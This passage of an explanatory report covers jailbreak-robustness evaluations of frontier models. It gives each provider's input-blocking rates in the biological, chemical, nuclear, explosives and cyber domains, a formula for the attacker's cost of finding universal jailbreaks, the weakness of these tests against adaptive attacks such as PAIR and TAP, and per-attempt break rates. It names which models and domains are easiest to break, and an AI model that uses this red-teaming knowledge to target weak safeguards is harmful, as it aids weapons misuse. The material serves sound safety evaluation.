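Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each provider blocked these plain requests before the model generated anything. The ranges cover two sets of requests, one of which is more technical and the other more openly harmful.

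| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 81–100% | 97–100% | 81–83% |
| Chemical | 100% | 0–3% | 0–3% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–8% |
| Explosives | 100% | 6–11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 81–94% | 0% | 0% |

Biology was the only domain where all four providers blocked most requests in advance, and also the only one where random search found no universal jailbreaks. In the other four domains, Gemini blocked at most 3% of requests and Grok at most 39%, and both had universal jailbreaks. This suggests that input monitors help, although providers may also have strengthened their other safeguards for biology.

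Protection in one domain does not carry over to the rest. Expert guidance led to ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, it led to about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

Safeguards can stop jailbreaks without blocking requests before they reach the model. GPT-5.6 Sol let nearly all the plain chemical requests through to the model and still had no universal jailbreak for chemistry, so its refusal training or later monitors must have stopped the attacks. In the cyber domain, refusals are a less likely explanation because the model refused only 59% of cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests. The monitors probably stopped many of the cyber attacks, though this is uncertain because OpenAI and FAR.AI used different attacks.

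### Estimating a cost when nothing is found

A search that finds nothing can still limit how common universal jailbreaks are. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that n random ones all fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 trials gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 334 combinations on average. Multiplying this number by the cost of testing one combination gives the attacker's minimum average cost.

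The same bound allows for up to 300,000 jailbreaks, which is 0.3% of 100 million combinations. It applies only to random combinations of these 67 building blocks, and only if the test would detect a universal jailbreak among the combinations tried.

Timm and colleagues use a more detailed version. They imagine an attacker who knows the building blocks, tests each combination on a few requests, and runs a longer test only on those that do well. The expected cost of the first universal jailbreak is

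cost = c × [K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)] × (V / W) × R

The symbols mean:

- c is the average price of one attempt.
- K₁ is the number of requests in the short test, set at 8.
- K₂ is the number in the long test, set at 103. This is enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence.
- s is the share of combinations that pass the short test.
- V is the number of combinations tried.
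- W adds up each combination's chance of passing both tests, so it is roughly the number of universal jailbreaks among them.
- R is a correction for near-duplicates. It raises the cost when the successful combinations are variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

If no attack works, W is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues then apply the rule of three, setting W to −ln(0.05), or about 3. This gives a lower bound on the cost of about $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak.

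This bound is less precise than it looks. Dividing $14,200 by 334 gives about $43 per combination. The bound is the same for an attacker who skips the short test, so it seems to assume that nearly every combination is tested on all 103 requests. The random search on Grok 4.5 cost only about $3.65 per combination, or about $1,200 for 334. Models differ in price, so $1,200 is not an estimate for Claude Fable 5, but much of the $14,200 comes from the assumed cost of testing. An attacker could also succeed sooner. If 0.3% of combinations worked, the chance of finding one within the first 100 would be about 26%.

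FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000. These two figures were calculated differently, as the $58 is simply the money spent per jailbreak found. Excluding biology, the detailed formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The $14,000 bound is still more than 100 times the cost in Grok's cheapest domain, but about 46 times the cost in Gemini's. The ranking of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions.

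### Attacks that adapt to the replies

FAR.AI's test excluded adaptive attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, which use the target's replies to improve the next prompt. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the strongest systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress, but running a new search for every model and request would have cost too much. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore evidence only of resistance to fixed attacks, and the $14,200 is not a minimum price for an adaptive attacker.

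A model can also have no known universal jailbreak and still answer some harmful requests. Franco's small version of TAP succeeded on 5% of requests to Claude Fable 5. Those successes would count in FAR.AI's test only if one reusable method worked on three-quarters of a domain.

### Per-attempt rates on newer models

Gray Swan measures something closer to these occasional successes. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and include both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. The table gives the per-attempt break rates for three closed models released in November 2026:

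| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three models did slightly worse on biological misuse than on chemical misuse, even though developers tend to guard biology most heavily. The two benchmarks use different requests and attacks, so this does not show that the biological safeguards are weaker.

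Some requests are much harder to break than others, so these rates cannot be compounded to find the chance of at least one success over many attempts. They can be added to find the expected number of successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. Someone who makes 20 typical attempts from the biological benchmark before losing their account would expect 0.58 successes against GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.24 against Gemini 4 Neon. At most 58% of such attackers could therefore get at least one answer from Astra, and the true share would be lower if some got several. Without a limit on attempts there is no such ceiling, so how well a low per-attempt rate protects a model depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices failed attempts.
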